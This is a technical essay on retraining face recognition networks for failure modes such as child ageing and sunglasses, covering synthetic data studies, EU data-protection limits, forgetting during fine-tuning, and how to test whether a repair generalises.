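The most direct recent comparison of real and synthetic training images concerns children, whose faces change so quickly that their templates go out of date. In *Mitigating Longitudinal Performance Degradation in Child Face Recognition Using Synthetic Data*, Hossain and Schuckers (2026) fine-tuned two copies of MagFace, a network trained on general face photos. They used real photos from the Young Face Aging dataset for one copy and the same photos plus 3,500 synthetic faces for the other.

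The table shows the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common.

| Network | Photos 6 months apart | Photos 36 months apart |
|---|---|---|
| Original MagFace | 1.18% | 2.49% |
| Fine-tuned on real photos | 0.73% | 1.83% |
| Fine-tuned on real and synthetic photos | 0.07% | 0.98% |

At 36 months, retraining on real photos alone removed about a quarter of the original errors, and adding synthetic photos raised that to about 60%. These gains are large for so few images, but there are several reasons for caution.

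Hossain and Schuckers tested on only about 66 children, the 20% of the 330 that they kept out of training. If each child contributed equally, one would account for 1.5% of the same-person pairs. The two fine-tuned networks differ by only 0.85 points at 36 months, so one or two children whose faces changed unusually fast could explain the difference. Results at the other time gaps add little independent support because they come from the same children.

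It is also unclear what the network learned from the synthetic faces. The researchers trained a generator, StyleGAN2-ADA, on photos of the training children and sampled many faces from it. To protect the children's privacy, they discarded every face that a commercial matcher found too similar to a training photo, so the remaining faces should not look like any of the children. Yet the paper attributes the gains to "identity-preserving variations", as if the images showed the same children at other ages. It also does not state what identity labels the images had.

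If the researchers labeled each synthetic face as a new person, the faces gave the network more identities to distinguish from the real children, but no examples of how a person ages. If they gave each face the label of a real child, the labels were wrong by the standard of their own filter.

The results also suggest that the network mainly improved on children's faces in general, or on this camera and classroom, rather than on ageing. The network trained on both kinds of image had an error rate between 1.08 and 1.11 points lower than the original network's at 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 months, and 1.51 points lower at 36 months. If the synthetic images had mainly taught the network about growth, the benefit should have increased steadily with the time gap, but it was nearly constant up to 30 months.

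The extra images also more than doubled the training set of about 3,100 real photos. Hossain and Schuckers leave a comparison with ordinary alterations, such as crops and blur, to future work, so it is unclear whether synthetic faces were necessary. They also did not test either fine-tuned network on adults. Fine-tuning may have improved accuracy on children while reducing it on adults, which would matter more in an airport than in a school.

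### Legal limits on filling a gap

Collecting real faces also raises consent issues. Mi and colleagues note that most existing training sets use faces collected from the web without informed consent, and that several well-known sets were withdrawn because of objections. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), biometric data used to identify people is a special category, like data on health or ethnic origin, and a company needs a specific legal ground, such as explicit consent, to process it. In the United States the rules vary by state. Illinois, for example, requires a company to get a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry.

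Consent to one use of a photo doesn't automatically cover another, so an employee who provides one for an entrance badge hasn't thereby agreed to its use in training. For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act's *Article 10* requires developers' data governance to cover where the data came from and why it was originally collected. The act also bans AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or camera footage. The ban clearly covers galleries used for searching, but it is less clear whether it covers training sets.

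*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to widen the exception that allows the use of special categories of data to find and correct bias. Previously, the exception covered only providers of high-risk systems. It now also covers organisations that use those systems, as well as providers and users of other AI systems and models. The changes took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI* by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The exception is already available, although *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, reports that the deadlines for high-risk systems have moved to 2027 and 2028.

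The conditions are in the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, and several of them affect how a team can repair a face model:

- The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data", must be unable to do the job effectively.
- Other parties may not receive the data or have access to it.
- The developer must limit reuse, secure the data and control who sees it.
- The developer must delete the data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
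- The records must explain why the processing was necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

Because of the first condition, a team should probably try edited or generated images before it relies on the exception, and keep the results as evidence. The ban on access by others makes it hard to publish the photos as a shared test set. Having to delete the photos is awkward because engineers would like to repeat the same test after every later retraining. They may have to collect new photos or find another legal ground for keeping the old ones.

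The exception also covers only bias. A higher error rate for East Asian men in sunglasses would probably qualify, because it could lead to discrimination. An error rate on blurred photos that is equally high for everyone probably wouldn't, so the developer would need consent or some other ground under the GDPR. As of July 2026, a separate proposal to amend the GDPR had not passed, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

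The main argument for such an exception, set out in IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, is that organisations can hardly find or correct discrimination without data on the groups concerned. Critics reply that storing the data is itself a threat to privacy, that companies could abuse the exception, and that having the data doesn't guarantee a fair system. The last objection has some force for face recognition, because Jia and colleagues' training images raised accuracy for every group but widened the largest gap.

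Synthetic images reduce these legal problems but don't remove them. CFSM needed 70,000 photos of real people to learn its styles, and the generator in the child-face study learned from the faces of real children. Academic results also may not transfer directly to a product. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended act, shows that the act excludes systems built and used solely for scientific research, but not repaired models that a company sells.

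## Updating the model without losing what it could do

The quickest way to use the new images is to continue training the existing network on them alone, but this often damages its performance on ordinary faces. Engineers can instead mix in the original images, train a new network from scratch on the mixture, give some images more weight than others, or freeze the original network and train a small addition to it.

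### Why training on new images causes forgetting

Let $w$ stand for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Let $L_{\text{old}}$ be the average loss on the original images and $L_{\text{new}}$ the average loss on the new ones. Mixed training minimises

$$L(w) = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{old}}(w) + \lambda\,L_{\text{new}}(w)$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. If every image counts equally, $\lambda$ is the share of new images in each batch. Fine-tuning on the new images alone sets $\lambda$ to 1, which removes $L_{\text{old}}$ from the formula. Training then does whatever lowers $L_{\text{new}}$, and nothing stops $L_{\text{old}}$ from rising.

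An invented network has a single weight, $w$, with a loss of $w^2$ on the old images and $(w-1)^2$ on the new ones. It starts at $w=0$, the best value for the old images. Minimising the mixture $(1-\lambda)w^2+\lambda(w-1)^2$ moves the weight to $w=\lambda$.

| Share of new images, $\lambda$ | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

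A 10% share of new images removes about a fifth of the loss on new images and adds very little to the loss on old ones. Real networks have millions of weights, so some settings may work well for both kinds of image, and keeping $L_{\text{old}}$ in the formula steers training towards those settings. A lower learning rate also limits forgetting, because smaller training steps keep the weights closer to where they started.

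### How EFCS makes images of a chosen difficulty

Suri and colleagues compared eight ways of training on real and synthetic faces. They made the synthetic faces with Ensemble Feedback Controllable Synthesis (EFCS), which builds on CFSM's generator but takes feedback from three trained recognition networks instead of one. Because the three networks have different losses, a change that makes faces harder for all of them to recognize is more likely to work on other networks too, rather than only exploiting a quirk of one.

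For each labelled photo, the software takes CFSM's single step separately for each of the three networks, then combines the three redrawn photos into one training image.

The stated aim is an image that is harder than the original by a fixed amount $\delta$. With $x$ as the original photo, $x'$ as the redrawn one and $L_{\text{ens}}$ as the loss across the three networks, the usefulness of the redrawn photo is

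$$U(x') = -\,\big|\,L_{\text{ens}}(x') - \big(L_{\text{ens}}(x)+\delta\big)\big|$$

Suppose the original photo has a loss of 2.0 and $\delta$ is 1.5, so the target loss is 3.5. A redrawn photo with a loss of 3.4 scores −0.1 for usefulness. One with a loss of 2.1 is too easy and scores −1.4, while one with a loss of 6.0 is too hard and scores −2.5. CFSM does not set a target loss.

It is unclear how much this formula shaped the actual training images. Suri and colleagues also write that they select the images with the highest overall difficulty, which is a different aim. They also give two rules for combining the three redrawn photos. One keeps the photo with the highest loss, and the other takes the lowest value at each pixel, which would produce a darker blend.

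The method also makes stronger changes to photos that already have a high loss, which would include mislabelled and unrecognisable ones.

Suri and colleagues showed 63 people real faces next to generated ones. Participants with advanced knowledge of AI typically rated the similarity between 2 and 3 on a scale from 1 (very dissimilar) to 5 (highly similar). The researchers also asked whether both images showed the same person, but they give no percentages for the answers, so the share of wrong identity labels is unknown.

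### Eight training schedules compared

All eight networks had the same design. The real and synthetic training sets each held 211,500 images, 20 for each of 10,575 people. The table shows accuracy in percent on three public benchmarks, including CFP-FP, which pairs frontal with profile views. The last two columns show rank-1 accuracy on test sets the researchers made.

| Training | LFW | CFP-FP | AgeDB | Own synthetic test | Own real test |
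|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 98.88 | 91.33 | 90.98 | 73.1 | 94.5 |
| Synthetic only | 98.03 | 87.10 | 87.95 | 89.6 | 84.3 |
| Mixed, 25% synthetic | 98.83 | 90.21 | 91.00 | 84.4 | 94.0 |
| Mixed, 33% synthetic | 98.65 | 90.27 | 90.73 | 89.0 | 94.9 |
| Mixed, 50% synthetic | 98.68 | 90.57 | 90.70 | 98.9 | 99.2 |
| Real, then synthetic | 93.63 | 72.23 | 69.43 | 65.1 | 59.2 |
| Synthetic, then real | 95.58 | 76.69 | 80.83 | 54.1 | 74.2 |
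| Pretrained, then synthetic | 99.38 | 95.17 | 93.85 | 96.4 | 92.8 |

Training on real images and then on synthetic ones raised the error rate on LFW from 1.1% to 6.4% and lowered accuracy on AgeDB by more than 21 points. Suri and colleagues attribute this to the network partially forgetting what it had learned earlier.

Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because the network also did badly on the kind of image it had just trained on. It scored 65.1% on the synthetic test, while the network that had never trained on synthetic faces scored 73.1%. The same problem appeared in the reverse order, when further training on real photos lowered accuracy on the real test from 84.3% to 74.2%.

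The fine-tuning probably went wrong. Suri and colleagues list only one learning rate, 0.1, which is normal for training from scratch but high for fine-tuning. These two rows are therefore better evidence of what careless fine-tuning can do than of how much forgetting is unavoidable.

Training from scratch on a mixture of real and synthetic images avoided the collapse but didn't improve results on the public benchmarks. Across six of them, the network trained only on real images averaged 92.8%, and the three trained on mixtures averaged between 92.3% and 92.4%. The mixtures did worse in 15 of the 18 comparisons, though mostly by less than a point. On LFW, the real-only and half-synthetic networks differed by 12 pairs out of 6,000, which could easily be chance.

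The half-synthetic mixture had 423,000 images, twice as many as the real-only set, but training on it didn't improve results on these benchmarks. A fairer comparison would have used about 40 real photos per person. The original collection could have come close, since it averages 47 per person, but Suri and colleagues left out more than half of its photos. They also didn't train a network on images from CFSM or from random styles, so the results can't show whether feedback from three networks helps more than feedback from one.

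In the researchers' own tests, the half-synthetic mixture raised rank-1 accuracy on the synthetic test from 73.1% to 98.9%. Some gain is to be expected, since the same generator made the test images and the synthetic training images. But results on the real test also improved. At a false match rate of 0.001%, the share of same-person pairs that the network accepted rose from 74.5% to 96.3%. Accuracy on most public benchmarks fell slightly.

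One possible reason is that the networks had been trained on photos of the people in the tests. Suri and colleagues don't explain how they built these test sets or whether the sets share people with the training data. The training sets include all 10,575 people in the collection, so if the test photos came from the same collection, they show only people the networks were trained on. The public benchmarks are therefore better evidence of how well the networks would recognize new people.

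The best public results came from fine-tuning a pretrained network on synthetic images, but Suri and colleagues neither describe the pretraining nor report the network's accuracy before fine-tuning, so the synthetic images may have helped, harmed or made no difference. Deng and colleagues trained an ArcFace network on about half a million photos, without synthetic images, and it did slightly better than the fine-tuned network on both LFW and profile views.

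Most teams should probably first try fine-tuning a trained network on a mixture of old and new images, but none of the eight schedules does this. The closest evidence is the body-pose experiment with PoseExaminer, which used such a mixture and reduced errors.

### Giving some images more weight

Engineers can also change the balance by weighting each image's loss. Doubling the weight has the same average effect as showing the image twice as often, so there is the same risk of memorisation when there are only a few images. Lower weights can reduce the influence of images that are probably too poor to identify, as quality-adaptive margins do.

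Dilaver and Riggan (2026), in *Low-Quality Face Recognition using Center Aligned Representations and Local Margin Constraints*, tried a version of this for fine-tuning on poor images. Their software compares each image with its own person's centre and the five nearest centres of other people. From this it computes a clarity score $\hat p$ between −1 and 1, which is low when the image is about as close to the other people as to its own. The score for the correct person becomes

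$$z = s\,\big[\cos\theta - m(1+\hat p)\big], \qquad m = 0.4$$

where $\theta$ is the angle to that person's centre and $s$ is 64. The most ambiguous images get no margin and the clearest get 0.8. A larger margin makes an image pull harder on the network, so clear images have more influence.

Using this loss made almost no difference on TinyFace. Networks fine-tuned with it or one of three established losses all scored between 75.94% and 75.99%. Networks trained from scratch on ordinary photos scored about 4.5 points lower on TinyFace with a related formula than with the established losses. The choice of weights to train mattered much more than the choice of loss.

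### Small added modules

A network can't lose its original weights if training never changes them. Narayan, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *PETALface*, froze a trained recognition network and added small modules to some of its layers. Each module uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that researchers first developed for language models. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W_0$, the altered layer computes

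$$y = W_0x + \alpha\,W_{\text{up}}W_{\text{down}}\,x$$

Training adjusts only the two narrow matrices $W_{\text{up}}$ and $W_{\text{down}}$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. If $W_0$ has 1,024 rows and columns, it contains 1,048,576 weights. With a rank of 8, which means the narrow matrices are eight numbers wide, the module adds only 16,384 weights. $W_{\text{up}}$ starts at zero, so the altered network initially behaves exactly like the original.

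PETALface uses two such modules per layer and sets their relative strength from an estimate of image quality, so high-quality and low-quality images get different corrections. The researchers started with a network trained on 4 million photos of about 205,000 people and fine-tuned it on 7,804 very small face images of 2,570 people from TinyFace. The table compares the results, in percent. The column for IJB-C, a benchmark of mixed-quality images, shows the share of same-person comparisons that the network accepted at a false match rate of 0.01%.

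| Network | LFW | CFP-FP | AgeDB | IJB-C | TinyFace, rank-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.78 | 96.75 | 97.65 | 96.79 | 72.74 |
| All weights fine-tuned | 98.50 | 89.52 | 85.10 | 79.47 | 71.32 |
| Plain LoRA modules | 99.65 | 96.61 | 97.35 | 95.63 | 75.37 |
| PETALface modules | 99.68 | 96.61 | 97.40 | 95.67 | 75.45 |

Fine-tuning all the weights made the network worse at everything in the table, including the small faces it had just trained on. The added modules improved TinyFace accuracy by almost 3 points and preserved most of the network's other performance. Plain LoRA provided nearly all of this benefit, so a team could start with that simpler version.

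Some forgetting remained with PETALface, which raised the rejection rate on IJB-C from 3.21% to 4.33%. This increase of about a third is easy to miss when results are reported as accuracies. Freezing the weights guarantees the old behaviour only when the modules are switched off.

The modules trained only on the new images, without any of the original 4 million photos. They limit how the network can change instead of penalising mistakes on old images. This is useful to a team that had to delete its original training data or never had access to it.

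The damage in the table comes partly from how the researchers fine-tuned. Each new person needs a new centre in the classification layer, and these centres start as random numbers. The early corrections are therefore large and mostly meaningless, and they change the rest of the network before the centres have settled. Narayan and colleagues also blame large early updates for the forgetting.

Training only the classification layer at first should reduce this problem. *FaceMoE* (Narayan and Patel, 2026) did this before fine-tuning a whole network. Its design replaces one block in each layer with three alternatives, called experts, and sends each patch of the image to two of them. It reached 76.18% on TinyFace while using 1.66 times as much computation. But a plain network without experts scored 75.10% in the same experiments, far above the 71.32% in the table. Training the classification layer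 first probably explains much of that difference, though Narayan and Patel don't report how much the plain network forgot.

Narayan and Patel argue that the experts reduce forgetting because fine-tuning changes only some of them. This protection can only be partial, because two of the three experts are active for every patch and fine-tuning can also change the rest of the network.

**Switching the correction off.** Dilaver and Riggan developed another small module, with about 200,000 weights in a network of 116 million. When the system is in use, they multiply its correction by

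$$\omega = 1-q$$

where $q$ is an image-quality score between 0 and 1. A sharp photo with a score of 0.9 gets only a tenth of the correction, so the network treats it almost as it did before. This raised accuracy on AgeDB from 96.13% to 97.16% and on CFP-FP from 98.68% to 99.07%.

A quality score suits repairs for blur or low resolution. It would work badly for the sunglasses failures at the office entrance, because a sharp photo of someone in sunglasses could score highly and switch off the correction the photo needs. The engineers would have to replace the quality score with a sunglasses detector.

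Results on the hardest images improved but are still far too poor for a watch list. On SurvFace, a set of surveillance images, the module and the new loss together raised the share of enrolled people found from 10.7% to 14.7%, at a setting where 30% of searches for people outside the gallery raise a false alarm.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training runs an adversarial attack on each training image, then trains the network on the altered copy:

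$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le r} L(w;\,x+\epsilon,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ is its label, and $\epsilon$ is the change to its pixels, which the limit $r$ keeps small.

Kang and colleagues tested seven adversarially trained face networks on their 20 kinds of image damage. Their average accuracy ranged from 73.9% to 82.8%, compared with 91.2% to 93.9% for ordinary networks trained with the same loss functions. The adversarially trained networks also did worse on undamaged photos. With the ArcFace loss, accuracy on ordinary LFW photos fell from 99.7% to 94.9% under one adversarial training method and to 87.1% under another.

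Adversarial training helped in only one of the 140 combinations of network and damage, raising accuracy under salt-and-pepper noise from 64.7% to 68.3%. Training against tiny, carefully chosen pixel changes evidently doesn't protect against fog, blur or covered faces. None of the networks trained on the 20 kinds of damage, so these results don't test targeted retraining.

### Adapting the network while it is in use

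Test-time adaptation adjusts a network to the images it receives, without labels or a separate round of retraining. One common target is batch normalisation, a step inside many networks that rescales a value $v$ using a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\hat v = \frac{v-\mu}{\sigma}$$

The network normally uses a mean and standard deviation stored during training to normalize its internal values. If fog raises a typical value from 0 to 2, subtracting the stored mean leaves it too high, but subtracting the mean computed from the foggy images removes the shift. Engineers can restore the stored numbers at any time, so no earlier ability is permanently lost.

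*Lightweight Test-time Adaptation for Robust Out-of-distribution Face Recognition in Web Services* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to face recognition with ten of Kang and colleagues' kinds of damage. The method updates only the network's normalisation statistics and leaves its weights unchanged. Accuracy rose by up to 41.5% under the most severe damage. Gains under milder damage are bound to be smaller because there is less accuracy to recover.

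The best method also depends on the conditions. In *Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation For Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts*, Turnbull, Grover and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on a related task, recognising facial expressions, and found gains of up to 11.34%. Methods that make the network's predictions more confident worked best on clean images. When the new images were noisier than the training data, aligning their features with those the network had learned worked better.

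*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) identifies unreliable self-supervision as a problem for methods that adapt ordinary trained models. These methods have no correct answers to compare the model's output with, so they can't measure whether an adjustment has helped.

An office entrance adds a practical difficulty because people usually arrive one at a time. A mean taken from one face reflects that person as well as the light, but averaging over the whole morning mixes sunny and dark conditions. The network's behaviour also depends on which images it has recently processed, so testing the original network doesn't fully test the updated one used at the entrance.

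## Testing whether the repair extends beyond the failures used

A retrained network usually does better on the failures that prompted the retraining, but this doesn't show that it will recognise other people, in other sunglasses, through a real camera. Engineers can check whether it will with four tests, each more demanding than the last. In the office example, the failure mode is sunglasses and the training images are edited photos of people outside the company.

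### Four tests of a repair

The repeat test runs the new network on the same failure cases. If it still gets them wrong, the training images or the training itself were inadequate. Passing means little, because the network may have memorised any cases that were in its training data. The cases were also chosen because the old network got them wrong, so almost any change would improve the result. A pair that scored 0.49 against a threshold of 0.50 might pass after retraining on the original data with a different random seed. A useful control is a second copy of the network given the same amount of extra training without the new images.

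The same-generator test uses images of new people, with sunglasses added by the same editing software. Passing this test rules out simple memorisation, but the network may have learned only how this editor draws dark lenses. Suri and colleagues, for instance, gained about 26 points on a test made with their own generator, while scores on most public benchmarks fell slightly.

The real-photo test uses camera photos of people who did not appear in the earlier steps. If the retrained network passes, that is the first direct evidence that the repair works on real sunglasses, at least for similar cameras and people. As with CounterFace, engineers need to add pairs of different people in sunglasses to catch new false matches. They should compare the old and new networks at the same false match rate, with a separate threshold for each.

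The side-effect test covers other failure modes and ordinary images. Passing it shows that the repair did no harm large enough for the test to detect. LFW is too easy for this test, because the PETALface modules barely changed the score on it but raised rejections on IJB-C by a third.

No published face study appears to run all four tests on one repair.

### An early example from general image recognition

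Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, ran a similar test on a network that names objects in photos. People searched a collection of five billion web images for groups of similar pictures that the network often got wrong, such as bananas on kitchen counters. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the network on 600 images from 30 such groups, which covered six kinds of object, and another copy on 600 ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object. The table shows accuracy in percent.

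| Test images | Original network | Fine-tuned on ordinary pictures | Fine-tuned on failure groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images from the failure groups | 72.6 | 82.5 | 91.2 |
| The same groups, from a Google search | 76.7 | 82.9 | 90.6 |
| Contrasting groups | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.9 |
| ImageNet, the standard test | 88.4 | 88.5 | 88.4 |
| The six objects in five other test sets | 78.0 | 82.1 | 84.0 |

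The repair also helped on images from another source and did not reduce accuracy on ImageNet. However, retraining on ordinary pictures alone produced 9.9 of the 18.6 points gained on the failure groups and 4.1 of the 6 points gained on the other test sets. Without that comparison, a reader would have credited the failures with the full gains, when they added only 8.7 and 1.9 points.

Gao and colleagues used the contrasting groups to check for overcorrection. The original network often mistook lemons beside tea for consommé, so they tested whether the new one could still recognise consommé. In face recognition, pairs of strangers in sunglasses provide the same check.

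### Leaks between training and testing

Test results are too good if information about the test has reached the training process, most obviously because the same people appear in both the training and test data. Dai and colleagues removed from a network's test set everyone who seemed to be in its training data, and left the network unchanged. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the false non-match rate rose from 0.46% to 1.65%. At 1 in a million, it rose from 1.38% to 19.14%, although labeling errors may explain part of that increase. Random removals that left a test set of the same size had no such effect.

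This bias doesn't cancel out when engineers compare two networks. At the one-in-a-million setting, one network's error rate was 3.2 times another's before the removal and 1.5 times afterwards. A repaired network has often trained on extra people, so it has an unfair advantage over the old one if any of them appear in the test. *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data* reports that the bias is larger on harder test sets, which engineers need for checking repairs.

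Real photos of a failure mode can also show people who are in the training set. Dai and colleagues checked five sets of masked faces against a widely used training set. In the two most popular, which came from web photos of Chinese celebrities, 60% and 49% of the people seemed to be in the training set. In the other three, which researchers had collected themselves, the share was 0.3% or less.

To find such overlaps, the researchers compared each test person with about two million training identities, using a network trained on a different collection. With so many candidates, even somebody who isn't in the training set typically has a best match with a similarity score of about 0.40. To set a cutoff, the researchers searched for 4,000 of the training identities with their own entries hidden. They chose 0.52 because only 0.1% of these searches produced a best match above it. People still need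 to inspect the matches, because in a hand check of those found for IJB-C, only about 69% of the ones that could be judged showed the same person.

If engineers edit the photos before dividing them into training and test sets, one version of a photo can end up in the training set and another in the test set. Using the same software to generate images for both sets causes a similar leak. Engineers should divide the people into training and test groups before any editing, and make some of the test images with different software.

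Repeatedly tuning a network against the same test leaks information about that test, even when the training and test sets share no images. Suppose engineers train 20 versions of a network, each with a true error rate of 5%, and test them all on the same 300 pairs. If their mistakes were independent, the best-scoring version would make only eight or nine errors on average, an apparent rate of just under 3%. Versions of one network share many mistakes, so the real effect is smaller, but the best score is still likely to understate the true error rate. Engineers should choose between versions using one set of people and keep another set for a single final test.

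### How many pairs a test needs

If each of $n$ independent pairs fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Each of CounterFace's combinations has at most 75 pairs. If a model has no failures on 75 pairs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 3.9%, so a perfect score is compatible with about one failure in 25. Showing that the rate is below 1% at the same confidence level would require 299 pairs without a failure.

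For a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the same formula requires 29,956 different-person pairs without a single false match. Even a network with a true rate of 1 in 20,000 would fail this test about 78% of the time. As a rule of thumb, testers who want to measure the rate usually collect enough pairs to expect either 10 or 30 errors. Ten errors give a margin of about ±62%, and 30 give about ±36%.

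The number of people matters as well. If every person is paired once with every other, $G$ people provide $G(G-1)/2$ pairs.

| Goal, for a rate of 1 in 10,000 | Pairs | Fewest people |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out a higher rate, if no false matches occur | 29,956 | 246 |
| Expect 10 false matches | 100,000 | 448 |
| Expect 30 false matches | 300,000 | 776 |

These numbers of people are minimums, because pairs that share a person aren't fully independent: somebody who resembles many others can cause several false matches. IJB-C has 15.6 million different-person comparisons, but Dai and colleagues estimate that they are equivalent to only about 1.2 million independent ones at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. That is plenty for this rate. At 1 in a million, they are equivalent to about 2.7 million, so testers should expect fewer than three independent false matches.

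Independent same-person pairs are scarcer, since 448 people provide only 448 of them, and extra photos of the same people add less than photos of new people would. The test set in *Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins* (2026) has 21,120 pairs, over three times as many as LFW, but they come from only 80 sets of twins.

Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023) show in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* that how reliable a confidence interval is depends on how strongly the pairs are related. One way to allow for this is to resample people instead of pairs. The software draws a new list of people at random, with repeats, then recalculates the threshold and the error rates. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results gives an approximate interval. This doesn't work when a test has no errors, because the resamples won't have any either. In that case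 the formula above is better, with $n$ as the number of people for same-person pairs.

To compare the old and new networks, engineers should run both on the same pairs and count the answers that changed. Suppose the office collects real photos of 300 people, with one pair of photos per person for testing sunglasses. The old network wrongly rejects 27 pairs and the new one rejects 15, because retraining fixed 16 failures and caused four new ones. If retraining made no difference, each changed answer would be equally likely to be a fix or a new failure, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would occur about 1.2% of the time. The improvement is probably real, but engineers should still examine the four new failures.

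### Making a hard test fair

Hard test sets can reveal differences that LFW can't, but any network would do badly on a set of impossible pairs. *Goldilocks Test Sets for Face Verification* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) introduces three sets that are difficult but not impossible. Hadrian compares clean-shaven and fully bearded photos of the same man, and pairs different men who both have full beards. Eclipse does something similar with very bright and very dark photos, and ND-Twins uses identical twins. Across 15 networks, average accuracy was 92.6% on Hadrian, 82.8% on Eclipse and 71.6% on ND-Twins.

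The researchers used each image in at most six pairs, gave demographic groups equal numbers of pairs, and kept each person within one of the test's ten parts. ND-Twins had too few people to fully meet the last two rules. The limit on repeated images mattered most. Without it, a few very difficult images dominated the results, and no network scored above 55% on Hadrian or Eclipse. Sharing people between the ten parts changed accuracy by no more than 0.15 points.

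Wu and colleagues also checked whether the type of photo caused the difficulty. Hadrian and Eclipse consist of police mugshots, while most networks train on web photos. All 15 networks scored above 99.7% on randomly chosen mugshots from the same collection, so the difficulty must come from the beards and lighting. A team that tests real photos of people wearing sunglasses needs the same control, using photos from the same camera of people without sunglasses.

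Selecting test pairs by a network's scores can bias the test. To avoid labeling errors, the researchers excluded same-person pairs that a network scored below 0.3, which would also remove the worst genuine failures. For Eclipse, they used a network's scores to find the hardest pairs. If engineers used the old network to choose test pairs this way, the new one would have an advantage, because the pairs would be those the old network handles worst. Choosing pairs by a visible condition, such as sunglasses, is fairer.

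A test can also be harder for some groups than for others even when each group has the same number of pairs. One ArcFace network scored 95.0% on the Black men in Eclipse and 65.3% on the white women. The researchers picked the hardest 1,000 same-person pairs from about 1,800 candidates for Black men and 7,000 for white women, with some filtering in between, so the white women's pairs were probably harder. The number of candidates can't explain the whole gap, since Black women had only about 2,100 and the network scored 73.3% on them.

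Even a well-made test may not cover the failure that engineers repaired. Hadrian includes only Black and white men, so it can't confirm a repair of the failures that thick beards on East Asian men caused in CounterFace.

### When synthetic tests agree with real ones

If real photos of a condition are too scarce, engineers may have to rely on synthetic ones. An early study, *On the use of automatically generated synthetic image datasets* (Colbois, de Freitas Pereira and Marcel, 2021), reported that a synthetic test often gave error rates and rankings similar to those from real photos, but its evaluation covered just 64 identities. When Borsukiewicz and colleagues later tested 24 networks on that study's dataset, SynMulti-PIE, the rankings had an average correlation of only 0.03 with those from real test sets.

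Even the best synthetic sets are better at ranking networks than at measuring their error rates. Accuracies on MorphFace and Vec2Face differed from those on real sets by about 3 percentage points on average. When the threshold allowed no false matches, false non-match rates differed by about 24 points. An error rate that drops from 9% to 2% on synthetic sunglasses therefore may not be 2% at the entrance.

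Realistic images don't guarantee reliable rankings either. By a standard statistical measure, images from the synthetic set CemiFace were closer to most of the real sets than MorphFace's were, but tests on CemiFace ranked networks less reliably. Borsukiewicz and colleagues recommend accepting a synthetic set only if it agrees with real sets about as well as they agree with one another. For accuracy, they suggest a correlation above 0.9, with the lower end of its 95% confidence interval above 0.75.

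That standard may still be too weak for checking repairs. The 24 networks differed widely in design and training data, and ranking such a varied group is easier than detecting a small change in one network. A more direct check is whether, among several retrained versions of one network, those that improve most on synthetic sunglasses also improve most on real ones.

### Searching again for new failures

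Testing a retrained model only on its old failures can't show whether retraining has created new ones. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in general image recognition in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. They trained networks to tell city cars from country vehicles, using pictures in which both the background and a nearby object usually matched the type of car. The background and the object were shortcuts, which are features that help during training but can mislead later.

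An ordinary network lost 15.4 points of accuracy when only the background was misleading and 11.0 when only the object was. One repair, which gave more weight to training images with misleading objects, cut the loss from misleading objects to 0.5 points but raised the loss from misleading backgrounds to 31.4. The repair still helped in the worst case, when both were misleading, reducing the loss from 68.8 to 54.9 points.

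The effect was much weaker on ordinary photos. Training with artificial watermarks reduced the loss from watermarks from 25.4 to 5.8 points, while the loss from changed backgrounds rose from 5.19 to 5.34. Li and colleagues count this rise as another case of one repair strengthening a different shortcut, but it is tiny.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) uses a simplified model to explain how such trade-offs arise. The true feature and each shortcut add their strength to a total when they point to the right answer and subtract it when they point to the wrong one. The network answers correctly if the total is positive. Suppose the true feature has strength 1.5 and two shortcuts have strength 2 each. If only the first shortcut misleads, the total is $1.5 - 2 + 2 = 1.5$, and the answer is right. Training the network to ignore the second shortcut lowers the total to −0.5, which makes the answer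 wrong. If both shortcuts mislead, the same training raises the total from −2.5 to −0.5, but the answer is still wrong.

Experiments with bird photos showed the same pattern. Removing the network's reliance on backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% when only a watermark was misleading, but raised accuracy in the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%. In a separate experiment, Alavi used pictures of cats and dogs and repaired four of eight shortcuts. Accuracy fell by an average of 42 points when only the other four were misleading, so the repair did not extend to them.

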